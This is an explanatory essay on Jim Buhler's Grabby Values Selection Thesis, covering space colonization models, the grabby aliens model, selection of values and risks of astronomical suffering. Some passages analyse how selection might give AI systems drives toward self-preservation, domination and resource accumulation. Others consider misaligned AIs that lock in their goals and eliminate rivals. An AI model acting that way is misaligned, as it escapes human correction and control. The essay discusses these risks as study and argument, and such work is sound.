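# Jim Buhler's Grabby Values Selection Thesis: space expansion, selection of values and suffering risks

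## The 2023 series and the grabby aliens model

Jim Buhler proposed the Grabby Values Selection Thesis on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. Under this thesis, the agents that control most of the universe's resources should tend to have values that favour quick expansion through space, because the civilizations and AIs that expand quickly will end up with most of those resources. Concern for suffering is probably not one of these values, because an agent that wants to avoid causing suffering must put effort into caution that a less scrupulous rival can put into expansion. If so, people who care about the far future may have reason to work more on preventing vast future suffering and less on preventing some kinds of human extinction.

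Buhler takes the word "grabby" from a model of alien civilizations. It means prone to expand quickly and to take control of territory and resources. He writes for longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists work on existential risks (x-risks), which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Others work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The two concerns can conflict, because a civilization that survives and spreads could also spread suffering, whereas extinction might leave our region of space empty.

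### The five posts

Buhler makes the argument in *What values will control the Future?*, a series of five posts. The series is dated 24 March 2023, and its last post appeared on 18 July. The Existential Risk Alliance funded most of the work.

The opening post, *Predicting what future people value*, argues that trying to predict our descendants' values is worthwhile. Buhler is responding to the view that it wastes time because those values will either resemble ours or be impossible to foresee. Against the first possibility, Buhler answers that values have changed a great deal through history and that people tend to believe, wrongly, that the changes stop with them. Against the second, Buhler holds that research has already made significant progress and that too few people pursue it. When a reader asked what the progress was, Buhler pointed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human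 Evolution* (2004) and the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), but conceded that one could not credit them with successful predictions. In another reply, Buhler admitted becoming more sympathetic to a version of the view that the post attacks. The case that few people do this research is therefore much stronger than the case that it can succeed.

The research takes its name, axiological futurism, from John Danaher of NUI Galway (axiology is the theory of what is good and bad). In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), Danaher distinguishes a normative inquiry into how human values should change from a predictive inquiry into how they are likely to change. Buhler's is predictive. Danaher argues that prediction matters even to someone who believes in eternal moral truths, because people's awareness of those truths and attitudes towards them still change. Danaher answers the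 objection that such work is hopelessly speculative by saying that it aims to map possible paths and plan for them rather than make precise forecasts. Danaher's own sketch covers the coming decades. Buhler can use Danaher's answer only to a limited extent, because the thesis forecasts which values will be more common than others on a scale of galaxies.

The second post, *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* (9 April), challenges the hope that advanced civilizations will discover what is objectively right and do it. Buhler lists seven conditions for this to happen. There must be a moral truth, and agents must be able to find and recognize it. They must then find something they take for it, accept it even if it is deeply counterintuitive, be correct about it, act on it without practical mistakes, and never drift away from it. Even agents who met all seven might lose to others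 who care only about expansion. Buhler imagines a Denmark that follows the moral truth and must divide its effort between expanding and ensuring that its expansion does good, while a France that wants only territory puts all its effort into expanding.

One reader observed that people do not meet several of the seven conditions, yet moral facts still sometimes influence them. Buhler accepted this. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on such questions, suggested that a civilization may need to do philosophy and be influenced by its results to become truly powerful, in which case competition could favour the truth. Buhler had not seriously considered this and gave it some weight, but thought it required intelligence and goals to be far more closely linked than they appear to be.

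*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* followed on 6 May. It states the thesis and distinguishes selection among the members of one civilization from selection between civilizations. Buhler calls the thesis trivially true and the size of the effect uncertain. The fourth post, published on 10 July, applies the thesis to suffering. It argues that competition to settle space favours agents who care about creating good things but little about avoiding suffering, an effect it calls the Upside-focused Colonist Curse. The final post, published on 18 July, summarizes the series and lists open questions. One near the top of the list is the likelihood of an early value lock-in, a state in which the values steering a civilization or AI stop changing for a very long time.

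### Hanson's leading edge

Buhler describes the thesis as a generalization of an idea in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Hanson wanted to know how colonists would behave after a wave of interstellar settlement had travelled for a long time. In his model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there, and launch more seeds. Let x be the distance a seed travels and T the time from one landing to the next. If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the trip, each colony delivers G = N/A seeds to the next region.

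Suppose that colonists at the front could regularly multiply, so that G were greater than 1. Some of them could then trade a little of that growth for speed, by leaving sooner or flying further. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. A front is stable only when nobody can do this any longer, which means that the colonists who remain there are the ones whose strategy achieves

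maximum x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

When the constraint binds, G equals 1, meaning that on average one of the seeds that leave an oasis survives to settle another. Colonists who spend resources on anything other than settling new oases fall behind. Hanson therefore concludes that those at the front will "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge", an outcome that nobody needs to intend.

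Hanson explicitly assumes that the speed of light limits travel, that colonists' values vary or mutate, and that colonies are free to act on those values. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first, and that the wave has room to travel long enough for selection to settle behaviour at the front. A decade later, Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) raises a different doubt. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection can act over many generations. Settlers who could cross very long distances in one go would pass through few generations, so selection would have much less opportunity to act.

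Buhler's thesis is about who controls most of space, but it has a real gap concerning what happens behind the front, where Hanson notes that most of the colonized volume eventually lies. In the model, stragglers keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. But Hanson lists changes in preferences under selection, and slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences, among the things the analysis leaves out. A commenter on Buhler's second post argued that people in the interior may descend mostly from fast expanders without facing the same pressure themselves, and that conditions there could favour long-term survival and efficient use of materials. Buhler replied that this needed more thought and reading.

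Other writers had already described how competition could erode human values. Bostrom considered futures in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organization but leads, in words that Buhler quotes, to "the gradual elimination of all forms of being that we care about". Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Value erosion* defines it, after Dafoe, as a process in which competition could spread countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. When a human value reduces competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers an incentive to sacrifice it. Competition does not always have this effect (carmakers advertise safety because buyers pay for it), so the argument applies only to contests in which nobody rewards the value at stake.

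Buhler considers the claim about suffering weaker than these broader claims, and so easier to accept. Bostrom and Dafoe describe the loss of human values as a whole, while Buhler says that one of these values, the concern to avoid bad things, is at a particular disadvantage. A wish to fill as many stars as possible with happy lives could survive the competition, since it is a reason to expand. The claim about suffering could therefore be true even if the broader ones are false, though it still requires selection strong enough to matter.

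### The grabby aliens model

Hanson's 1998 paper concerns a single wave of colonists. Buhler relies on a later model for rivals from elsewhere. That model, from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), estimates when and where expanding civilizations appear in the universe.

The grabby aliens model builds on a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. In Carter's model, a civilization can arise from dead matter only after n "hard steps", each of which would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never complete them all. The chance that a planet completes them within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is therefore 64 times as likely to produce a civilization.

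Earth's history gives a rough idea of n. On planets that succeed, each hard step lasts equally long on average, and so does the habitable time left over. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about 4. For galaxy-sized volumes, Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

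This makes humanity look early. About 95% of stars last longer than the sun, some roughly two thousand times longer, and under the power law advanced life is much more likely to appear on planets with that much time. With six hard steps, today's date falls within the first 1% of arrival dates for advanced life if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years. Even if no planet stays habitable beyond 10 billion years, today's date falls within about the first 11%.

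Grabby aliens would explain this by setting a deadline. In the model, a grabby civilization is one that expands steadily, visibly changes the volume it controls, and lasts until another such civilization displaces it. New civilizations like ours cannot arise inside that volume. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that sees an apparently empty sky must have arisen before then, so the date of humanity's arrival is unremarkable. The model has three free parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from a different kind of evidence.

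| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power n: how steeply the chance of a grabby civilization's birth rises with time | Timing of events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Timescale k: how soon grabby civilizations appear | Humanity's present date, on the assumption that it is a representative birth date for a grabby civilization | Gives the overall birth rate to within roughly a factor of two |
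| Speed s: how fast they expand | The absence of visibly altered regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

The estimate of speed rests on a selection effect. When a typical grabby civilization is born, others already hold a third to a half of the universe, so if they expanded slowly, we would see them as enormous patches in the sky. Very fast ones travel close behind their own light, so most of those we could otherwise see would already have reached us, and humanity would not have arisen.

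From these three parameters, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, if civilizations that meet stop and keep what they have. Our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. That range reflects uncertainty about the parameters. The middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years with a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, and from about 0.2 to 0.9 billion years with a power of 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light.

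These numbers depend on the assumption that grabby civilizations exist. We can infer from the empty sky how fast they must expand if they exist, but not whether they exist. The main evidence for them is humanity's earliness, but it also counts against them. If grabby civilizations fill the universe for most of its habitable future, most observers who ever live will probably belong to one, and we apparently do not.

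### What the model gives Buhler

Buhler draws the connection in a separate post, *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*. Based on the work of Hanson and colleagues and Tristan Cook's 2022 replication and extension of their model, Buhler expects that humanity will eventually meet grabby aliens or their AIs if it expands, and that aliens will eventually settle our corner of the universe if it doesn't. The second expectation matters most for Buhler's argument because it changes the alien counterfactual, meaning what would happen to our region of space if another civilization settled it in humanity's place. Human extinction would then delay the region's settlement, perhaps by hundreds of millions of years or more, but not prevent it.

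This raises three questions, and Buhler thinks the answers all depend on what the aliens value. Would a meeting lead to cooperation or conflict? Is settlement by humanity better than settlement by aliens, and what does that imply for the importance of preventing extinction? Should humanity concentrate on something that grabby aliens are likely to neglect? One reader replied that these questions have little practical importance now, because any superintelligence that meets aliens on humanity's behalf will be better than we are at inferring their values. That may be a good reason to set aside the question about meetings, but it is a weak reason to set aside the one about extinction, which affects what people choose to work on today.

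Buhler also writes that thinking about alien values seems no harder than modelling how aliens spread. This understates the difficulty. Hanson and colleagues could fit their model to the current age of the universe, the geological record and the lack of visible aliens, but nobody has a comparable observation that bears on what aliens value.

The model does not include values. It also cannot show that selection favours some expanding civilizations over others, because it gives every grabby civilization the same speed, leaving no variation in speed for selection to act on. Hanson and colleagues defend that assumption partly by citing competitive pressure to expand faster and the tendency of species, cultures and organizations on Earth to spread into new territory whatever the motives of individuals. Because selection is one of their reasons for the assumption, citing the model as evidence for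 selection would be circular. In the model, a civilization's territory depends on when and where it arises, and the earliest civilizations tend to end up with the largest volumes. Values could still affect whether a civilization becomes grabby. The model treats the chance of becoming grabby as an unknown, one in R. Hanson and colleagues allow that internal selection may only very rarely produce sustained, rapid expansion, though the few exceptions could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

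## The Grabby Values Selection Thesis and the strength of selection

Buhler's argument in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* is short enough to write out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents' values differ in how strongly they favour expansion. Some agents want to spread for its own sake, some want to spread because it serves another goal, and some have moral reasons to hold back.
2. All else equal, agents whose values favour expansion more will expand more.
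3. Agents who expand more end up with more resources.
4. Therefore, all else equal, values that favour expansion will be more common among the agents that control the most resources than among agents in general.

Few people would reject these premises, which is why Buhler calls the thesis trivially true. But the conclusion gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. It would hold in a universe where values that favour expansion are 1% more common among the powerful, or in one where no other values survive. Buhler's inferences about suffering and extinction require an effect much closer to the second case.

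The phrase "all else equal" also sets aside other factors that affect a civilization's territory, including when and where it begins, its technology, luck, and whether it survives long enough to leave its planet. These factors dilute the effect of selection if they are unrelated to values, but could reverse it if they are related. In a comment on the post, Will Aldred listed self-destruction among the filters that act on values, with nuclear brinkmanship as the example. A civilization that strongly wants territory may be more likely to fight a ruinous war at home before it reaches space. Expansion-prone values could then be rarer among the civilizations that reach space than among those that never do. The premises don't exclude this, because they compare only agents who are alike in every other respect.

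The argument also assumes that colonists pass their values on to their descendants. If the descendants inherit the territory but freely adopt new values, the colonists' expansion will do little to spread their own values.

### Selection within and between civilizations

Buhler distinguishes two kinds of selection. Within a civilization, members with more expansion-prone values gain a growing share of its resources. Between civilizations, those with more expansion-prone values end up with more territory.

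Buhler thinks that whether selection within or between civilizations matters more depends mainly on how likely an early value lock-in is, meaning one that happens before expansion-prone values have had time to win out within the civilization. After a lock-in, members can no longer drift towards values that expand better, and whoever controls the civilization can stop the more expansionist members from gaining ground, so only selection between civilizations remains. If there is no early lock-in, Buhler expects selection within civilizations to matter far more because it has much more room to operate, a point Buhler credits to Hanson.

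An example with invented numbers, not Buhler's, illustrates the difference. Suppose two civilizations start expanding towards each other on the same date, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 90%. When they meet, the faster one holds 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%, of the line between them. In directions where neither has a rival, the faster one fills about a third more volume in the same time. A small head start can outweigh the difference in speed. If the two begin a billion light years apart, the slower one gets half the line by starting about 50 million years earlier, and birth dates in the grabby aliens model can easily differ by more than that.

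Suppose one group within a civilization has values that let its resources grow 1% more per generation than everyone else's. After n generations, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's has grown by a factor of 1.01ⁿ, which is about 2.7 after 100 generations and roughly 21,000 after 1,000. A group that began with a thousandth of the civilization's resources would hold about 95% of them after 1,000 generations. If a lock-in froze everyone's share after 100 generations, the group would have less than 0.3%.

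The advantage compounds within a civilization because each generation competes again, whereas civilizations in the grabby aliens model expand once, meet their neighbours and stop. However, the figure of 21,000 is very sensitive to its assumptions. With an advantage of 0.1% per generation instead of 1%, the factor after 1,000 generations falls to 2.7. Nobody has measured such an advantage or knows whether it would last that long.

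One critic of *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* argued that Buhler cannot have strong selection both between civilizations and within them, because any surplus that a civilization's members use to compete with one another is unavailable for expansion. "Cancer cells don't build spaceships," the critic wrote. The comparison relies on a common view of cancer, described by Okasha (2021) in *Cancer and the Levels of Selection*, in which selfish cells proliferate in the short term at the expense of the whole body, though some biologists reject that view. Buhler replied that the thesis does not require members to maximize their own reproduction. He claimed only that those keenest on colonizing space will colonize more of it. This answers the objection with a weaker claim, which is again about the direction of selection and not its strength.

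Another objection to selection between civilizations is that even slightly grabby ones might travel at nearly the speed of light. A commenter suggested that very efficient propulsion, perhaps using small black holes, would make this possible, and Buhler called this a very good point. Buhler had earlier told the writer Magnus Vinding that the thesis implicitly assumed that top speed is hard to reach, so that a civilization's speed depends on the share of its resources it devotes to spreading. Buhler agreed that the selection effect becomes drastically weaker if every civilization can reach top speed without devoting a large share of its resources to spreading. Values could still affect whether a civilization expands at all and how soon it starts.

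Another commenter described a kind of selection that would not need many generations. Suppose that only civilizations that reach "technological completion", the most advanced technology possible, come to dominate, and that reaching it requires covering half of one's planets with computer chips. A civilization that finds this abhorrent will refuse, and others will subjugate it or wipe it out. How many values this eliminates depends on how many routes lead to technological completion. If there are many, a civilization can avoid the steps it objects to, whereas a single route would exclude every civilization that refuses any of its steps. This may be the best case for strong selection between civilizations, because refusing one required step can matter far more than being slightly slower. But the argument depends on which routes exist, and nobody knows that yet.

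### Reasons to expect strong selection

Buhler gives two reasons why selection within a civilization may be stronger than people would guess. One is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Buhler expects it to make selection particularly fast and strong, but does not explain how. A plausible mechanism is that software copies itself quickly, so a thousand generations of AI agents could pass in far less time than a thousand human ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, summarize a related argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources.

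Such arguments depend on who does the selecting. Developers who choose which systems to copy may favour obedience, much as breeders favour docile animals, and only systems that spread without anyone's permission would compete as wild organisms do. AI could also end selection, since a powerful AI that keeps its goals fixed and prevents rivals from arising is one of the most obvious ways value lock-in could happen. Transformative AI therefore supports Buhler's case only if it speeds up competition for a long time before anyone uses it to stop competition.

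Buhler's other reason comes from Hanson's essay *This is the Dream Time* (2009). Hanson argues that people today can hold false beliefs and "non-adaptive values", meaning values that reduce their success at surviving and multiplying, because their wealth cushions their mistakes. This cannot last if population eventually grows faster than the economy. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, which Hanson considers impossible with the roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms in our galaxy. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, keep having many children while richer societies have few. Over the long run, such groups would outgrow the economy and push income per person down to near subsistence. Descendants that poor could not keep values that put them at a large competitive disadvantage.

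Hanson says this happens "unless strong central controls prevent it". A reader of the essay doubted that reproduction would stay free, since whoever was in charge would restrict it where it caused problems. A civilization with locked-in values might well have such controls, so Hanson's argument gives little reason to expect strong selection there, and Buhler already expects selection within a civilization to stop after lock-in. Hanson also thinks a few choices in our era could permanently change what our descendants can do. If one of those choices produced a lock-in, values formed during the Dream Time, under unusually weak selection, could last a very long time.

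Fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift* (2024), Hanson wrote that he had recognized in the essay that cultural variety and selection pressures had fallen sharply, but had not considered how hard and painful it might be to raise those pressures again. Adaptive behaviour may still return eventually, but Hanson's later view makes it less safe to assume that it will return smoothly, or before a lock-in.

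### Doubts about selection within a civilization

One commenter on the thesis post guessed that selection is extremely weak between civilizations and fairly weak within them. As evidence, the commenter cited the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. The people trying to control AGI seemed to the commenter only somewhat more grabby than average, and even this trend could reverse if, for example, the US government nationalized the projects. The commenter argued that strong selection needs many diverse agents who compete over a long period, with the successful ones gaining influence or reproducing more.

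Buhler answered by imagining a corrigible AGI, which lets its overseers correct it and change its goals. Its values would not be locked in, so the values of the people directing it could keep competing. Suppose some of these people are "pure grabbers", who value expansion more or less for its own sake, and the others are "safe grabbers", who want expansion only if it is safe. The AGI helps each group roughly in proportion to its size. If the groups run separate programmes, Buhler expects the pure grabbers to win the race, and likewise expects AI laboratories that focus on capabilities to beat those that focus on safety. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' programme to make it more careful, they slow it down. Over time they change their values or get expelled, except for a few who do not push hard for safety.

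The story shows how selection could continue after AGI, but only if the AGI is roughly aligned with its creators, remains correctable, and has values that stay open to change. Buhler accepts that the race will happen only under roughly these conditions, and that this kind of selection has barely begun on Earth, since nobody is yet racing to settle space. The story also requires that the safe grabbers fail to protect themselves. If they can foresee losing their influence, they have good reason to seek a binding agreement while they still have some, and a corrigible AGI might be able to enforce it, which would lock in a compromise.

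Even a long race might not shape most of a civilization, because selection pressure at the frontier may not reach the interior. The critic who raised this point also argued that selection is limited whether or not values drift. If the first colonists' values stay fixed, selection at the frontier has little variation to act on, and most of the civilization ends up about as expansionist as its most expansionist founders, but no more so. If values drift widely, the frontier may produce extreme expansionists, but the interior can drift towards quite different values. Even with fixed values, however, the effect could be large, because selection among the founders alone could turn a tiny expansionist minority into a majority.

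Aldred raised a different problem in the comment that mentioned self-destruction. Aldred's model starts with every possible value equally likely and then narrows the range. Natural selection favours values that help organisms survive and reproduce, cultural evolution changes those values less predictably, and filters such as self-destruction and the desire to settle space narrow the range further. The creation of AI could undo much of this narrowing. If aligning AI with its makers' values is hard, some of the agents that reach space will be misaligned AIs, and Aldred expects their values to be spread more evenly than those of evolved beings. The size of this effect depends on how many civilizations lose control of their AI, how far the AI's goals differ from the intended ones, and how many civilizations recognize the danger and never build such AI.

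Buhler welcomed Aldred's breakdown and linked to it in a footnote. Its effect on the thesis again depends on lock-in. Scattered values give later selection more variety to act on, so a long competition among the resulting AIs could favour the grabbiest even more strongly. But a misaligned AI that fixes its goals and tolerates no rivals would carry whatever values it had into space. Any selection for grabby values would then have to happen between civilizations. That selection would be weaker if, as the preemptive colonization argument holds, agents with very different values would all expand first and pursue their other aims later.

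### Moral truth as a competing influence

Selection would also matter less if advanced civilizations all converged on a moral truth. *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* gives seven conditions for this, including that such a truth exists and that agents never drift away from it. Buhler is sympathetic to the idea that some experiences are objectively good or bad, but highly sceptical of moral truths that do not depend on sentience. Buhler also sees no reason to assume that anyone could identify the truth with enough certainty, especially if it is more complicated than "pleasure is good and suffering is bad", and adds that those who found it might ignore it. Buhler cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, who would read a book containing the moral truth out of interest but feel no obligation to obey it.

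Even agents who met all seven conditions could lose the race, as in Buhler's example of a scrupulous Denmark competing with a France that wants only territory. If settling space risked a terrible war with France or aliens, the Danes might conclude that they should stay home. The size of France's advantage depends on what the moral truth requires. If it required filling as many planets as possible with flourishing life, the Danes would also have a strong reason to expand quickly. Buhler doubts that the moral truth is so favourable to expansion, though someone who does not know the moral truth cannot be very confident about this.

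Wei Dai suggested that civilizations must do philosophy, and be motivated by the results, to become truly powerful. This challenges the assumption that finding the truth brings no competitive benefit. Dai's evidence is that philosophy seems to have helped the West become dominant, for example by inventing logic and science. If Dai is right, civilizations that span galaxies would tend to discover whatever facts exist about which preferences one ought to have. Dai was very uncertain about this and admitted having little idea what doing philosophy consists of.

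Buhler conceded that powerful civilizations might well meet the last five conditions, which concern finding, accepting and following the truth, and that those that failed might fall behind. But power doesn't affect whether a moral truth exists or whether anyone could recognize it. Buhler also argued that Dai's view would make the orthogonality thesis "almost completely false". This thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant agent could in principle care only about making paperclips.

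This appeal to orthogonality is weaker than Buhler suggests. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, while Dai's suggestion concerns which minds become common and powerful. Paperclip maximizers could be possible and still be rare, or usually lose. Another commenter made the similar point that orthogonality could be false of minds produced by natural selection and true of minds produced by a particular machine-learning method. The more doubtful part of Dai's argument is the link between ability and motivation. A civilization could use logic and science to build better ships without caring about ethics. Dai's own example of the West's rise fits this reading. Science gave the West firearms and better boats, whether or not philosophy made it more moral, and another reader pointed out that its rise involved genocide and colonization.

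A reader of the series made a similar argument, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch. On Deutsch's view, lasting growth of knowledge requires tolerance, respect for truth, and institutions open to criticism. A society without them clings to its dogmas, accumulates errors, and eventually fails to solve its problems. Expanding civilizations would therefore need open, error-correcting values. The same openness would improve their ethics, so they would either care about reducing suffering or have a good moral explanation for not doing so.

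Deutsch's view implies that openness is a competitive advantage, without assuming that every intelligent agent wants to be good. This advantage may not extend to ethics. A society could welcome criticism of its physics and engineering, where mistakes can destroy its ships, while neglecting the interests of beings who cannot criticize it or fight back. The advantage may also be temporary. In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson expects our distant descendants to know almost everything worth knowing and to make important discoveries very rarely. If that happens while much of space is still unsettled, a dogmatic society that had copied the necessary technology could compete without being good at discovery.

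## The Upside-focused Colonist Curse

Buhler applies the thesis to suffering in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (2023), which Buhler considers probably the most important post in the series. The Upside-focused Colonist Curse is the idea that competition to settle space favours agents who care little about avoiding suffering, because they need not sacrifice any expansion for caution. Buhler expects this to happen both within and between civilizations.

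Buhler considers the curse, like the broader thesis, almost trivially true, but its size deeply uncertain. The Effective Altruism Forum's short topic entry, *Upside-focused Colonist Curse*, also leaves open whether the effect is significant compared with competing effects. Its size depends largely on how much expansion an agent must give up to avoid causing suffering, and on whether it can put off that sacrifice until the race is over.

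### The disvalue penalty

Buhler imagines two groups competing for a planet, a solar system or a larger region. Members of one group have "humane values", so they value things like pleasure and regard suffering as bad. Members of the other are "positive utilitarians", who also value things like pleasure but regard nothing as bad. Both groups want to fill as many stars as possible with what they value, but the humane agents know that more power to create good things also brings more risk of vast suffering.

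An agent's disvalue penalty is the amount of what it regards as bad that it would have to cause to create the most of what it regards as good. Suppose humane agents would expect to cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value if they ignored suffering and maximized value, on a scale where one unit of value makes up for one unit of suffering. Their penalty is then x/10. The positive utilitarians have a penalty of 0 because they regard nothing they cause as bad.

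If x were 2, for example, reckless expansion that created 1,000 units of value would also cause 200 units of suffering, so the humane agents would count it as worth 800. They would sacrifice up to 200 units of value to prevent all that suffering, whereas the positive utilitarians would sacrifice none. If x were 10, the suffering would cancel out the value, and the humane agents would have no reason to expand unless they found a safer way. Buhler expects even stronger selection against agents who give suffering more weight than the humane agents do.

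The penalty is therefore the most value an agent would give up for caution, and the actual loss could be much smaller. If a safeguard prevented all 200 units of suffering but required giving up one unit of value, the humane agents would lose only 0.1% of what they could create. Buhler compares the penalty to the "alignment tax", which is what developers give up to make an AI safe, and says that humane agents are in the position of people who work on AI safety while others race to build more capable systems. The comparison is imperfect because the alignment tax is what developers give up for safeguards, while the disvalue penalty is the harm that agents expect without them. A large penalty puts humane agents at a large disadvantage only if safeguards require them to give up a lot of value.

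Almost any agent that regards something as bad has some penalty. Buhler gives the example of Bob, who likes buildings and dislikes trees. Bob could apparently settle space without creating any trees, but an error, a change in his values or a conflict with other agents might still lead to a universe full of them. Buhler thinks suffering is harder to avoid than trees. Negative reinforcement, in which a mind learns to do whatever stops or avoids something unpleasant, may be useful for many tasks, unlike trees. Pleasure and suffering are also much more alike than buildings and trees, so a small error in a project to create happy minds could produce miserable ones. The technology for creating good things on a vast scale could also help sadists, or people bent on retribution, to create suffering.

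Expansion might also let humane agents relieve suffering that others cause. Buhler replies that causing suffering seems far easier than reducing what other civilizations cause, so expansion should still increase the risk overall. But this overlooks that staying away does not keep stars free of suffering if positive utilitarians will settle every star that humane agents leave alone. Humane agents who judge their choices by outcomes would therefore often want to arrive first, even at some risk of causing suffering themselves.

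Positive utilitarians may also have a reason to slow down. In a comment on Buhler's post, Charlie Guthmann pointed out that hasty expansion could lock in a less efficient way of turning resources into value. Selection depends on how much more caution the humane agents need than their rivals.

### Expanding first and pursuing other aims later

According to the preemptive colonization argument, agents with very different values would all expand first and pursue their other aims later, so selection would barely favour some values over others. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and the long-term future, made a detailed case for this in a 2012 blog post. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast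 as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at nearly top speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

Both civilizations would use von Neumann probes, machines that travel to a new star or galaxy, build copies of themselves and send the copies onward. Each probe needs an AI and astronomical and technical information, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Instructions to create happy lives later might add only a billionth to this, and could be as simple as an order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier. The engines, factories and shielding could weigh orders of magnitude more than the data storage, so Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might slow a probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10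 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Random differences, such as the spacing of stars or damage from meteorites, would matter far more.

If reachable space had no limit, even a one-trillionth advantage would eventually decide the race. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would have surrounded the Eudaimonians and taken almost everything. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and probes can reach only those within a few billion light years. Shulman therefore thinks selection has limited room to act. It would also have little variation to act on. Digital probes can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes significant mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

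Hanson had worried that colonists would "burn" the cosmic commons by using up vast resources for slight gains in speed. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to do some of this early on, when expanding faster gains more resources for happy lives than it consumes. As unclaimed space runs out, extra speed wins less territory, so the Eudaimonians could cut back well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled. One commenter agreed with Shulman but warned that this strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

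A civilization that starts late can also lose very little territory. In an example with invented numbers, not Shulman's, two equally fast civilizations are due to meet after a billion years, but one first spends a million years working out how to avoid causing suffering. Its rival gains only half a million years of extra travel before they meet, so the late civilization loses about 0.05% of the distance it would otherwise have covered. If it had left on time but travelled 1% slower, it would have lost about 0.5%.

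Delays matter much more when rivals start close together. If they are 10 light years apart and travel at almost the speed of light, a delay of five years reduces the latecomer's share of distant space from a half to about a quarter. After 10 years, the rival's probes arrive before the latecomer has launched any. Groups within a single civilization start even closer together. Unlike a civilization whose nearest rivals are very far away, a faction whose neighbours are already launching probes usually can't stop to think without losing much of its share.

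Buhler finds some of Shulman's assumptions poorly supported but accepts much of the argument, and uses it to answer an objection to the curse. The objection is that, by the same reasoning, selection acts against every value except the desire to grab as much as possible, including the values of positive utilitarians. Buhler concedes that selection acts against positive utilitarians, but cites Shulman's argument that the effect is very small. The curse therefore requires Shulman's argument to hold for agents who want to create good things but not for agents who want to avoid bad ones.

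### What humane agents could not postpone

Buhler agrees that humane agents could postpone some decisions, such as how to create happy minds without causing much suffering, if they are patient enough. But he compares a general policy of expanding first and preventing suffering later to developing AI capabilities first and making AI safe later, when it may be too late. He gives five reasons why some of the work cannot wait, and notes that readers can accept the general claim without accepting all five. Even one sound reason would show that the curse exists, but its strength depends on which reasons are sound, because some imply only a one-off delay and others imply a lasting handicap.

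**Conflict with other agents.** Humane agents must work out how to avoid disastrous conflicts before they meet anyone, which takes time and resources. For distant civilizations, this means a single delay at most, and perhaps none, because their probes could leave at once while researchers at home studied the problem and sent instructions after them. If the frontier moves at 99% of the speed of light, a message sent a million years after launch will reach it about 100 million years after launch, long before a meeting that is a billion years away. The handicap would last only if avoiding conflict meant repeatedly giving up territory, for example by yielding to every aggressive neighbour. Rival groups within one civilization have much less time, since they could be in conflict from the start.

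**Suffering in useful computations.** The programs that run a colonization effort might include simulated beings that can suffer, or "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger program that can themselves suffer. Humane agents would have to deal with this before using the programs. If they could find painless programs that worked equally well, only the research would delay them. If the painless programs were slower or used more energy, the agents would be at a disadvantage for as long as they kept expanding.

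One commenter on Shulman's post worried that the probes themselves might suffer, with each failed probe experiencing something like death from starvation. Someone replied that probes consist largely of engines, fuel and shielding, which leaves less room for computation, and the commenter became somewhat less pessimistic. If computation uses only a small part of a probe's resources, even an inefficient painless program would slow the probe very little. But large colonies might run far more demanding programs, and nobody knows what kinds of computation can suffer.

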